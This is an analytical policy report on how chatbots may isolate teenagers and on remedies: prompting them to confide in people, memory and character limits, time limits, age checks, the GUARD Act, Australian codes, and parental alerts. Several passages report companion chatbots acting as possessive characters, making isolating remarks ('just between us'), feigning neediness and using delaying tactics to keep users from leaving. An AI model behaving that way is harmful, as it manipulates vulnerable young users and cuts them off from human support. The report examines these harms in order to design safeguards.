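A chatbot can avoid isolating remarks and still leave a girl with a secret that no other person knows, so it could also help her tell someone. The best evidence that this would be worthwhile is still the Dutch survey, in which teenagers who confided a private secret had fewer problems six months later than those who kept it. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's encouragement makes teenagers confide more.

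Some young people already use chatbots to prepare for difficult conversations. Hopelab's interviewees had asked how to raise something awkward at work and how to word an email to a grieving friend. For the girl who cries at lunch, the chatbot could first ask who has reacted well to bad news before. She could then decide how much to say and when, and draft a first sentence such as "Lunch has been horrible lately, can I sit with you?" The chatbot might also ask who she would try next if the first person laughed.

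One objection is that sending a teenager to someone else too soon will feel like rejection. Some of Hopelab's interviewees had turned to chatbots after people had failed them or asked for a rest. One had confided in a friend about trouble with a partner until the friend went through a break-up and didn't want to hear about conflict. Another held things back because her best friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke. If someone like this writes one sentence about how she feels and gets a helpline number in reply, she may conclude that the chatbot doesn't want to hear about it either.

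This objection is persuasive, though it rests on what young people said about friends and parents rather than on a test of chatbots' referrals. It mainly concerns timing. If the teenager is not in immediate danger, the chatbot can let her explain what is wrong before asking about other people in her life. It shouldn't wait weeks to ask, because by then she may no longer think of turning to anyone else.

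Some young people are also reluctant to confide in friends because they think it would burden them, and a chatbot could question that belief. One young woman said "you don't want to trauma dump all over your friends", but Hopelab cites research suggesting that talking through problems usually does friendships more good than harm. The chatbot could ask whether she would mind if a friend came to her with the same trouble. Most people wouldn't, and she may not have considered it from the friend's side.

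Preparing with a chatbot could still replace the real conversation, as when a girl polishes her first sentence for three evenings and never says it. The chatbot could suggest a time to talk, perhaps on the bus tomorrow, and ask afterwards how it went. If she decides not to tell anyone about an ordinary friendship problem, the chatbot should accept that, since constant prompting would feel like the parental pressure she was trying to avoid.

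### Limits on memory and characters

A chatbot's memory of past conversations makes a teenage girl feel known, and it lets what she confided earlier affect new replies. Switching memory off should interrupt both effects. Each conversation would start without, for example, months of complaints about her mother, and the chatbot could no longer claim to have supported her through everything.

The drawback is that a chatbot without memory can't ask how the conversation on the bus went. SB 1119 partly deals with this by letting those aged 16 and over return to a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Younger teenagers apparently won't have that exception, although they may need more help. The law does let companies keep information needed for the safety of a child of any age.

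Switching memory off also does nothing about a single very long conversation. A girl who talks until three in the morning can tell the chatbot a lot about herself in one night, and its safeguards are likely to weaken as the conversation goes on. Companies would also have to limit the length of conversations or check how their chatbots behave late in them. SB 1119 mentions limits on long exchanges as one possible safeguard for older teenagers whose chatbots have memory switched on.

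Limits on chatbot characters interrupt stories in which a jealous boyfriend or needy friend gives a teenager a reason to stay away from real people. Character.AI made a separate version for teenagers that restricted romantic and mature conversations. SB 1119 will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, claiming to have emotions, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

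A chatbot playing a best friend or a kind father can be just as possessive as one playing a boyfriend. Some apps also unlock new abilities as a reward for frequent visits, or make the chatbot seem to need daily attention, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*. A girl could feel obliged to look after even a cartoon dragon. Restricting this neediness in every character would make more sense than banning only romantic ones.

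A complete ban on characters would remove some benefits, such as the chance to practise what to say to a crush. A company could instead allow role-play but have the chatbot drop its character whenever the user mentions something from real life. If a girl tells a chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend that her actual mother is worried, the chatbot should stop playing him and answer plainly.

### Breaks and time limits

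Time limits could keep chatbots from taking up time that teenagers would otherwise spend with people. A girl who is locked out of a chatbot for four hours may spend some of that time with people, as adults did when they gave up AI for two weeks. One young adult in the Hopelab interviews got so used to instant answers that they became irritated when friends were slow to reply. Enforced breaks might make a two-hour wait for a friend's reply seem normal again.

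SB 243's reminders are too infrequent to do much. The Raines' lawyers allege that Adam talked to the chatbot for 3.7 hours a day. Even he would have seen only about one reminder a day if he had talked without stopping, and perhaps none if he had spread the time out. SB 1119's two-hour daily limit would have cut his use by nearly half. Most users would never reach that limit, judging by the 28-day trial with OpenAI.

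A time limit can't replace rules about what a chatbot says, because a chatbot needs only a few seconds to tell a boy not to confide in his mother. The two-hour daily limit also covers only one company's companion chatbots, so a teenager can reach it on one app and open another.

When teenagers talk to chatbots may matter more than how long they talk. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours in ChatGPT for Teens, which should protect sleep and end some of the longest late-night conversations. But night is also when a teenager is least likely to reach anyone else. A young woman told Hopelab that she asked a chatbot about stress at four in the morning and learned a technique for calming down. If the chatbot had been unavailable, she might have slept, or she might have lain awake feeling worse.

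A strict time limit is most dangerous when it cuts off a teenager in crisis. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts 58 minutes into a one-hour limit, the chatbot shouldn't stop responding two minutes later. It could end ordinary conversation at the limit but keep helping her reach a crisis line or wake someone in the house. She should also be able to leave easily, without the delaying tactics that some companion apps use. SB 1119 will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often.

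### Ending open-ended chat

The most drastic change is to remove free conversation. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the company acted under legal and regulatory pressure after the death of a 14-year-old user. The paper adds that later research found the loss highly distressing for some users. Meta has also restricted minors' use of its AI, which the paper attributes to the company's own judgement about safety.

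Ending open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI prevents its characters from telling a child that nobody else understands her, if the company correctly identifies her as a minor. But a teenager who has no other confidant is left without one. The change also affects only some of the teenagers who confide in chatbots, since far more of them use ChatGPT than Character.AI.

Do and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on what happens when companies change or remove AI companions. They identified 30 such changes between February 2023 and May 2026, ranging from shutdowns to new limits on messages. They had enough data on 19 of them to compare Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after. They used software to classify about seven million posts and comments for signs of distress, and adjusted for trends in three unrelated communities.

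After a typical change, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it showed suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. These increases are modest. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before the change, about 2.2% would show it afterward. The estimate for suicidal expression is also uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

The kind of change mattered more. When a company removed or restricted something users relied on to maintain the relationship, the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was larger by a factor of about 1.46 than when it left those things alone. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a copy of old conversations, temporary access to the previous version or mental health support. Companies offered such help in only eight of the 30 events. Some of the distress seemed to fade within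 the fortnight, with stress falling by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend.

These results probably exaggerate the typical user's distress. Do and colleagues generally included a change only if users had complained about it or it removed the companion entirely. Upset people are more likely to post, so the share of unhappy posts can rise even if most users don't mind the change. The software might also mistake a joke about dying for a serious statement. The study can't show whether teenagers suffer more than adults, because few of the changes were aimed at vulnerable groups and the posts came from users of all ages.

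Even so, a child who loses a chatbot may not simply go back to her friends. In an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, people often described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A teenager who does this may end up with a chatbot that has fewer safeguards than the one she lost.

Warning people before they lose access to a chatbot seems to help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss if they were told in advance that an immersive AI conversation would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave about a month's notice. A company in the same position could also gradually reduce teenagers' time, let them save conversations they care about, and use the remaining chats to help each of them choose someone to talk to afterwards. It should cut off access immediately only if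 the chatbot is putting children in danger and the company can't fix the problem quickly.

Companies will need such a plan in California even if they keep open-ended chat. When SB 1119's rules start in July 2027, a 15-year-old who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may find that its memory of her is gone and that it stops after an hour. If nobody has warned her, she could feel that she has lost a friend overnight, even though the law is meant to protect her from isolation.

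## Telling teenagers from adults: age checks and bans

Most of these changes apply only to minors, so a company must first work out which of its users are under 18. It can't just ask, because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to claim to be 19. Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is old enough. Every method makes mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on whether the company gives minors a safer chatbot or shuts them out.

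### How companies check age

| Method | What it collects | Who it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birthday | A date the user types in | Anyone who lies |
| Age prediction, from how an account is used | Records of activity, sometimes including topics of conversation | Adults who behave like teenagers, and the reverse |
| Facial estimation | A selfie | People close to the age limit |
| Identity document | Name, date of birth and photograph, often with a selfie to match | Adults without a document, and minors who borrow one |
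| Signal from an app store or device | An age or age group already set on the phone | Anyone using a shared or wrongly set-up device |

Services still commonly check age by asking for a birthday. In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had a meaningful age check, and they relied mainly on the age users gave at sign-up. Asking for a birthday identifies teenagers who answer honestly and is almost no burden to adults, so it makes sense as a first step.

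Facial estimation software estimates a person's age from how they look, without needing their identity. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, tested six such programs. The best was wrong by about three years on average on a large set of visa photographs, so it will often estimate a 16-year-old's age as 18 or 19. A 2025 report on a trial for the Australian government also found that these programs were least reliable for people within a few years of the age limit.

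A company can allow for this by requiring users to look well over 18, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. If users pass only when the software estimates that they are at least 25, few 16-year-olds will pass, but many 22-year-olds will have to prove their age another way.

Signals from a phone could spare people from proving their age to every app. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on when they set up a child's phone. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if the flag is on. Parents would enter the child's age once, adult users would not have to do anything, and chatbot companies would collect no extra documents.

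The flag would work only if parents switched it on, and the many who have never talked with their teenager about chatbots may be the least likely to look for the setting. The flag also covers only the device it is set on. Emma, the girl in the North Carolina suit, used a school laptop, so a flag on her own phone would have made no difference.

### How ChatGPT does it

ChatGPT combines several of these methods. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describe the process, which OpenAI began rolling out widely in January 2026:

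1. Users who say they are 13 to 17 get the teenage version.
2. For other users, a model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. It considers the general topics they discuss, the times of day they are active, how their use changes over time, how old the account is and the age they gave.
3. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teenage version. OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. The account stays open, and a user who had the adult version before gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
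4. An adult who wants the adult version back can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It checks that the face matches the document.
5. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the pictures, and stops predicting that user's age.

The prediction can change, so a 16-year-old classified as an adult in March might be moved to the teenage version in May. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that teenagers don't need to create a new account or change anything. This helps a girl who confides in ChatGPT without telling her parents, because she gets the protections even if no adult knows to ask for them.

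But the model may be worst at recognising the teenagers who most need those protections. A girl who asks about algebra at five in the afternoon is easy to identify as a teenager, but she may look more like an adult if she writes about her parents' divorce at two in the morning. OpenAI could check this by comparing error rates for accounts used mainly for homework and accounts used mainly for personal troubles. Neither of its explanations gives any error rate.

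The best public figure comes second-hand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. It describes a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million young people. The rate may be lower now, because the system was only a few months old then and OpenAI says it is still improving it. It is unclear whether the 12% includes teenagers who had given their real age, who get the teenage version anyway.

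### Catching more minors means flagging more adults

Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to minors. Its system misses 12% of minors, as ChatGPT's reportedly did, and wrongly flags 5% of adults (an assumed figure). The company could also set the system to flag more accounts, so that it misses only 4% of minors but wrongly flags 15% of adults.

| | Misses 12% of minors, flags 5% of adults | Misses 4% of minors, flags 15% of adults |
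|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 | 4 |
| Minors correctly flagged | 88 | 96 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Share of flagged accounts that belong to adults | 34% | 58% |

The stricter system catches eight more minors but flags 90 more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra minor. Because there are nine times as many adults as minors, adults would make up more than half of the flagged accounts even though the system would classify 85% of adults correctly. On a service where only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, even the less strict system would flag 49 adults and about 18 minors.

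Flagging 11 adults to catch one minor may be reasonable if the company only moves flagged users to a safer version. A flagged adult can still ask about tax or recipes, and can send a selfie to verify their age if the restrictions are annoying. If a flag means losing access, the same mistake is much more serious, particularly for an adult who relies on the chatbot for company and has no passport.

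An age check could miss more minors when a company uses it to exclude them than when it uses the same check to move them to a teenage version. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT moves to the teenage version can still use it for homework, and may not bother to get around the check. One who loses a companion she talks to every night will probably start looking for a way back that evening, perhaps by holding the phone up to her older sister's face.

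Minors who get past a ban may also be worse off than those misclassified as adults by ChatGPT today, because a company that believes it has only adult customers has less reason to make its product safe for children. Mistaking a minor for an adult can matter much more when the adult version is very different, as it would be under OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations. The company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan and warned that minors would find ways in. OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in early March, according to The Decoder.

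Moving teenagers to a safer version of a chatbot helps only if that version is in fact safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teenage version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised, but other protections failed and some had become worse. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and wants teenagers kept off it until OpenAI fixes it. If the teenage version's protections don't work in practice, the case for shutting teenagers out becomes stronger.

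### The GUARD Act

Some American lawmakers want to ban minors from using companion chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, known as the GUARD Act, would require everyone who uses an "AI companion" to have an account and prove that they are an adult. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults. Companies would then have to recheck users' ages periodically.

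Companies would have to check age with more than a typed birthday. They could accept a government identity document, or age information that a bank, app store or phone's operating system had taken from one, or use any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether someone is an adult. They would have to block anyone the check identified as a minor from their AI companions, and each violation could cost up to $250,000. Separate criminal fines would apply for chatbots that expose minors to sexual content or push them towards suicide, self-harm or violence.

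The bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, calls it a targeted way to protect children. The Democratic senator Chris Coons wants Congress to act faster on AI than it did on social media, Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Blake Moore, who introduced the bill in the House of Representatives, expects it to steer minors towards spending time with people. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office.

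Supporters can also argue that a ban doesn't depend on a company training its chatbot well. If a girl can't use a chatbot, it can't tell her that her friends never understood her, and lawmakers would not have to anticipate every phrase that might isolate her.

But a ban's precision depends on how it defines a companion. The bill covers a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or "emotional interaction" and does one of several things, such as persistently showing affection, playing a character that presents itself as a social being, or having interactions that involve "emotional disclosures from the user".

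Suppose a girl asks ChatGPT to help her write an apology and mentions that she has been crying all afternoon. That is an emotional disclosure, and if ChatGPT replies kindly, a court might decide that the reply simulated an emotional interaction. OpenAI could respond by excluding minors from ChatGPT or training it to change the subject whenever one of them mentions a feeling. Changing the subject would make ChatGPT unlikely to become her only confidant, but it would also prevent ChatGPT from helping her work out how to tell her sister why she was upset.

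Civil liberties groups expect companies to be cautious. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, as predicting that companies will "restrict access, limit features, or block minors entirely". Critics also fear that children could lose homework help and customer service chatbots. The fear about customer service seems exaggerated, because the amended bill exempts programs that give only limited replies on a narrow subject. The fear about homework help is more plausible, since teenagers often use the same chatbot for schoolwork and for talking about their problems.

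Some criticism fits the original bill better than the amended one. The committee deleted a requirement for age checks on accounts with all AI chatbots and replaced it with one for companions, according to GovInfo, which publishes official US documents. The Record reported that people would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion, but the amended bill requires only periodic checks. The foundation (EFF) objects that parents could not give permission and that users could not appeal a wrong estimate of their age, and the amended bill still provides for neither.

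Another weakness is that the bill restricts companions regardless of what they say about other people. It would keep a 17-year-old from using a companion that urges him to call his brother, as well as one that claims to know him better than his brother does, while an 18-year-old could use either.

The GUARD Act has not become law. Bill Sponsor's *S. 3062* (2025) lists it on the Senate's calendar, so the full Senate can take it up. The House passed its own child safety package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August, some of them on chatbots. If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce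 the bill.

Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a bill in June to ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill then needed the governor's signature.

### Australia's rules

Australia started by restricting access to harmful material rather than companionship. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), which the technology industry drafted and the regulator enforces, require some services to check ages before showing people pornography, extreme violence or material that encourages self-harm. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that if a companion chatbot can produce such material, the company offering it must confirm that a user is 18 or older before giving access to the material. The company can check at login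 or only when the user asks for the material, or it can avoid the check by preventing the chatbot from producing it.

The codes don't require identity documents, and companies don't have to pass users' details to the government. Children face no penalty for getting round a check, but a company that ignores an order to comply can face a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

This is narrower than the GUARD Act, and it gives companies a reason to make their chatbots safer for everyone. But it does little about isolation. A company need not check ages if its chatbot never produces sexual, violent or self-harm material, even if the chatbot tells a 14-year-old to keep her troubles "just between us".

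In October 2026 Australia's House of Representatives tried to close that gap with an amendment to a bill on companies' duty of care. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment covers chatbot behaviour that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment would not stop children from using chatbots.

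Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the duty of care law on 25 November, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. If the Senate kept the amendment, Australia has a rule aimed directly at displacement. To enforce it, a regulator would have to show that a child was using a chatbot instead of people and that the chatbot had encouraged it. Researchers have found both hard to show, but a regulator can demand a company's test results, which most researchers never see.

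### Is 18 the right age?

Several studies of secrecy and friendship found differences between younger and older teenagers, for instance in whether secrecy from parents predicted later depression. None of the research shows a sudden change at 18. If these findings apply to chatbots, a 17-year-old needs much the same protections as a 19-year-old, but different ones from a 13-year-old.

A better argument for 18 is based on circumstances. Parents lose most of their legal authority over a child at about that age, so an 18-year-old has less reason to fear that confiding in her mother will lead to a new rule. But she may leave home and school that year, and lose the friends and teachers who saw her every day. On ChatGPT, someone with a verified date of birth moves to the adult version on turning 18, which could happen during a lonely first term at university.

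Two age limits would fit the evidence better than one. Children under 16 could have the strictest restrictions on characters and memory, and 16- and 17-year-olds could have more freedom, as SB 1119 allows to some extent. The limit at 16 would be difficult to enforce because software with an average error of about three years can't reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, and many 15-year-olds have no identity document to show instead. It would have to rely mostly on teenagers giving their real birthdays or parents setting ages on their children's phones.

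Companies would not need to know users' ages to enforce limits that protect adults as well. For example, a company could stop its chatbot from telling any user that it understands them better than their family does, and few adults would miss such claims. Age checks are easier to justify for features that adults have a good reason to want and children don't need, such as erotic conversation.

### Where excluded teenagers would go

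Moore hopes that minors without AI companions will turn to people. Some probably would, as adults did when they gave up AI for two weeks. But those adults had volunteered, and most presumably had someone to see. A teenager who started talking to an AI companion because his friends had dropped him can't simply go back to them.

Many teenagers barred from AI companions would turn to a general-purpose chatbot. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. A teenager who already does homework with ChatGPT could easily start confiding in it instead. She might be better off if ChatGPT flatters her less than the companion did, but the ban would not give her a human confidant.

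If the law excluded minors from general-purpose chatbots too, more of them would use an adult's account or look for a service that doesn't check ages. A teenager on an adult's account would lose the protections for teenagers, and the account's owner could read the conversation. Small services could be worse. eSafety found that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff, and that Nomi, Chub AI and Chai didn't direct users to crisis support when their systems detected talk of self-harm.

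Strict rules can still change what companies offer. After eSafety questioned the companies, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia, Chub AI blocked Australian users, Chai began charging for access to its companions, and Nomi promised further checks. A determined teenager can get around a block by disguising her location. A ban is therefore likely to work best on casual users, who may not bother to do this but were probably at the least risk.

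Researchers could find out more if states banned companions at different times. They could survey the same teenagers before and after a ban in one state and compare them with teenagers in states without one. They should ask which chatbots the teenagers use now and whether any person knows what is troubling them, because a fall in the use of companions would not by itself show that anyone had become less isolated.

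### Anonymity and stolen documents

Some people confide in a chatbot because they can stay anonymous. A man who drinks too much may admit it only because he never gave his real name. Under the GUARD Act, he would have to prove his age before using a companion chatbot, probably with a document or bank account that carries his name. Even if the company kept that information separate from his conversations, he might not believe it did, and might not mention his drinking.

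Age prediction relies on an account's activity and, in ChatGPT's case, the general topics of conversation, though it doesn't require a name. An adult who dislikes this can stop it by verifying their age with Persona, but that means showing a separate company their face or passport.

Collecting identity documents also creates a risk of theft. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had breached a company that handled its customer support. The hackers may have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. ChatGPT's appeals also go through an outside company, although deleting the images within seven days should limit how many a thief could take at once.

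The GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. That would help, but to repeat the checks, companies would have to either store proof of age or ask for it again. The Australian trial found that some providers were preparing to keep more data than they needed, in case regulators later asked for it.

ChatGPT's teenage users mostly avoid this risk, because only someone who wants the adult version has to send a picture. The GUARD Act would require proof of age from every adult who used a companion and any minor who tried to. The chatbot company only needs to know whether a user is over 18. A phone or an independent checker could confirm that without passing on a name, a face or even a birthday, and the checker would not need to know which chatbot the user wanted to talk to.

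## Parental alerts, monitoring and a teenager's privacy

A company that knows a user is 15 can also let her parents monitor her use. If she has told only a chatbot that she is in danger, an alert to her mother could get her help the same day. But many teenagers confide in a chatbot because their parents won't find out, and they may stop if they think it will alert their parents.

Parental oversight can reveal very little or almost everything. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she has been harming herself since her girlfriend left her, and her parents don't know that she likes girls.

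| Measure | What her parents would learn | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as hours when the chatbot is unavailable | Nothing about her conversations | OpenAI, Meta |
| Activity report | How long she spent and which characters she used | Character.AI |
| Topic summary | That she asked about "Relationships" or "Health and Well-being" | Meta |
| Emergency alert | That she may be harming herself | OpenAI, Meta |
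| Full transcript | Everything, including the girlfriend | None of the three, but a parent with her password could read it |

A parent can check a topic summary every week. An alert reveals something more serious, but most parents will never receive one.

### What the companies offer

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent and teenager agree to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent can then switch off features such as memory and set Quiet Hours, but can't read any conversations. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, and ChatGPT tells the parent if the teenager does.

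OpenAI may alert a linked parent if trained reviewers identify a serious risk of self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if it has deactivated the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help. It doesn't quote the conversation, and OpenAI won't supply a transcript even if a parent asks. OpenAI says in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that its own full-time employees review everything its software flags and that it aims to alert parents within an hour.

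Besides alerts, Meta offers parents summaries of the topics their teenagers discuss with its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* says that parents who supervise a teenager's account can see up to ten topics from the past week, but not the messages themselves. The teenager can see the same list. A topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer the question, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

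The topics are broad. If a boy asks how to comfort a friend, his list will show "Relationships", a heading that can also cover couples, family and "self-identity". His father can't tell whether he asked about a friend or about being gay. This protects the boy's privacy, but a suspicious father may assume whatever he fears most.

In July 2026, Meta started alerting parents when teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says that staff check every conversation its software flags, and alert the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta accepts that this will sometimes alarm parents needlessly. In October it extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

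Character.AI tells parents less. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes a weekly email that covers a teenager's time spent and favourite characters. The teenager has to turn the reports on by entering a parent's email address, which teenagers with something to hide are unlikely to do. Futurism quotes the accompanying promise that "your chat content will stay private". The reports also matter less now that minors can't have open-ended chats on Character.AI.

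### The case for telling parents

Adam Raine's parents didn't find out what he had told ChatGPT until after he died. In eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, his mother says that ChatGPT knew he was suicidal and did nothing. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company already had the information it needed to alert his parents.

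Adam had also tried to get his mother to notice an injury. A parent can easily miss or misread a hint like that, but an alert that her son may be suicidal is much clearer. With that warning, she could have stayed with him, taken him to a doctor and locked away anything dangerous in the house. A chatbot can't do any of these things, and a 15-year-old friend can do little of this.

Laura Reiley (2025) makes a similar argument in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*. Her daughter, Sophie, hid her worst thoughts from her family and therapist but not from ChatGPT. Reiley points out that a human therapist who heard them might have had to break confidentiality. Sophie was 29, so a parental alert would not have covered her. Her case also shows why confidentiality matters, since she may have told ChatGPT more than she told her therapist because ChatGPT could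 not act on what she said.

Parents can be especially helpful when a teenager has an eating disorder. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she supports the alerts because one of the most effective treatments actively involves parents in restoring the teenager's weight. She acknowledges that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem.

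OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) argues that a false alarm is better than silence. This is persuasive for a family in which a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation, but less so if it leads to a beating or if the prospect of alerts stops teenagers from confiding at all.

Bereaved parents can't know that an alert would have saved their child, but they are surely right that it would have given them a chance. That doesn't show that alerts help teenagers overall. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that OpenAI should have tested them on a smaller group first, to check whether they flagged the right conversations and whether they led to better outcomes for the teenagers.

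### Whether the alerts arrive

Alerts can help only if they reach parents in time. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this in its October assessment of ChatGPT. Its testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who was harming herself, and two teenagers with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about these problems from the start, but no parent account received an alert.

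OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

The institute did receive four alerts from two accounts that its testers had used for weeks. The first account's two alerts came before the teenage version launched, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The second account's two alerts came after the launch, both within an hour of testing on those subjects.

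The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but two accounts are too few to establish this. Reviewers might also have suspected that some of the new accounts were tests, since a real teenager rarely opens an account and describes a crisis in the first few messages. If the institute is right, the design would be a bad one, because a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could mention suicide for the first time without her parents hearing of it.

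Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the second account's result sound worse than it was. Psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of those messages called for crisis resources, and one account sent them all, so a parent wouldn't need a separate alert for each. It is more worrying that the new accounts triggered no alerts and that neither alert showed when the conversation had taken place. Without that information, a parent can't tell whether their child was in danger last night or last week.

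Alerts also miss any teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's. OpenAI has not disclosed how many accounts are linked, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Golin says the overwhelming majority of parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. He would rather have companies make the safest settings the default than rely on parents to choose them.

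### Why most alerts could be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few teenagers are in danger. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 500 are in acute danger. A detector that catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 400 correct alerts and 995 false ones.

| | In acute danger | Not in acute danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 995 |
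| Not flagged | 100 | 98,505 |

If every flag led to an alert, the company would send 1,395 alerts, and only 29% would concern a teenager in acute danger. As with age prediction, most of the flags are errors, even though the error rate is small, because teenagers who are not in acute danger far outnumber those who are.

Human review can make alerts much more accurate. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the false flags and one in ten of the true ones, parents would receive 360 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 78% would be right. But the company would miss 40 more teenagers in danger. Its staff would also have read private conversations of 995 teenagers who were not in acute danger, most of whom would not know this had happened.

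Linking accounts matters even more. If one in ten families had linked their accounts, and teenagers in danger were as likely as others to have linked accounts, the parents of only 36 of the 500 would be alerted. A company could do more good by persuading more families to link their accounts than by spending years improving its detector.

Some false alarms are useful. A girl who isn't suicidal may still be miserable, and might be glad that her mother asked. But a boy who had only quoted a gloomy song could decide not to tell the chatbot anything real.

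### When monitoring backfires

Parents who pry can end up knowing less about their teenagers' lives. In *"I still haven't found what I'm looking for"*, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch teenagers for three years, starting at about 13, and also questioned both parents. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, mothers and fathers reported knowing less a year later. Teenagers who felt invaded became more secretive, which helped to explain why their mothers reported knowing less. The study didn't find this for fathers.

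Prying may not have caused the secrecy. A mother may search her son's room because she suspects something, and whatever she suspects may also be why he tells her less. But the result is consistent with the research on overcontrol, in which teenagers who felt controlled told their parents less, while ordinary questions did not have that effect.

For chatbots, the finding applies most directly to a father who secretly reads his daughter's conversations. It applies much less to an emergency alert, which she agreed to when they linked their accounts and which may never be sent. Topic summaries probably fall in between. Meta suggests that parents look at the topics together with their teenager, which should make the summaries feel less like spying.

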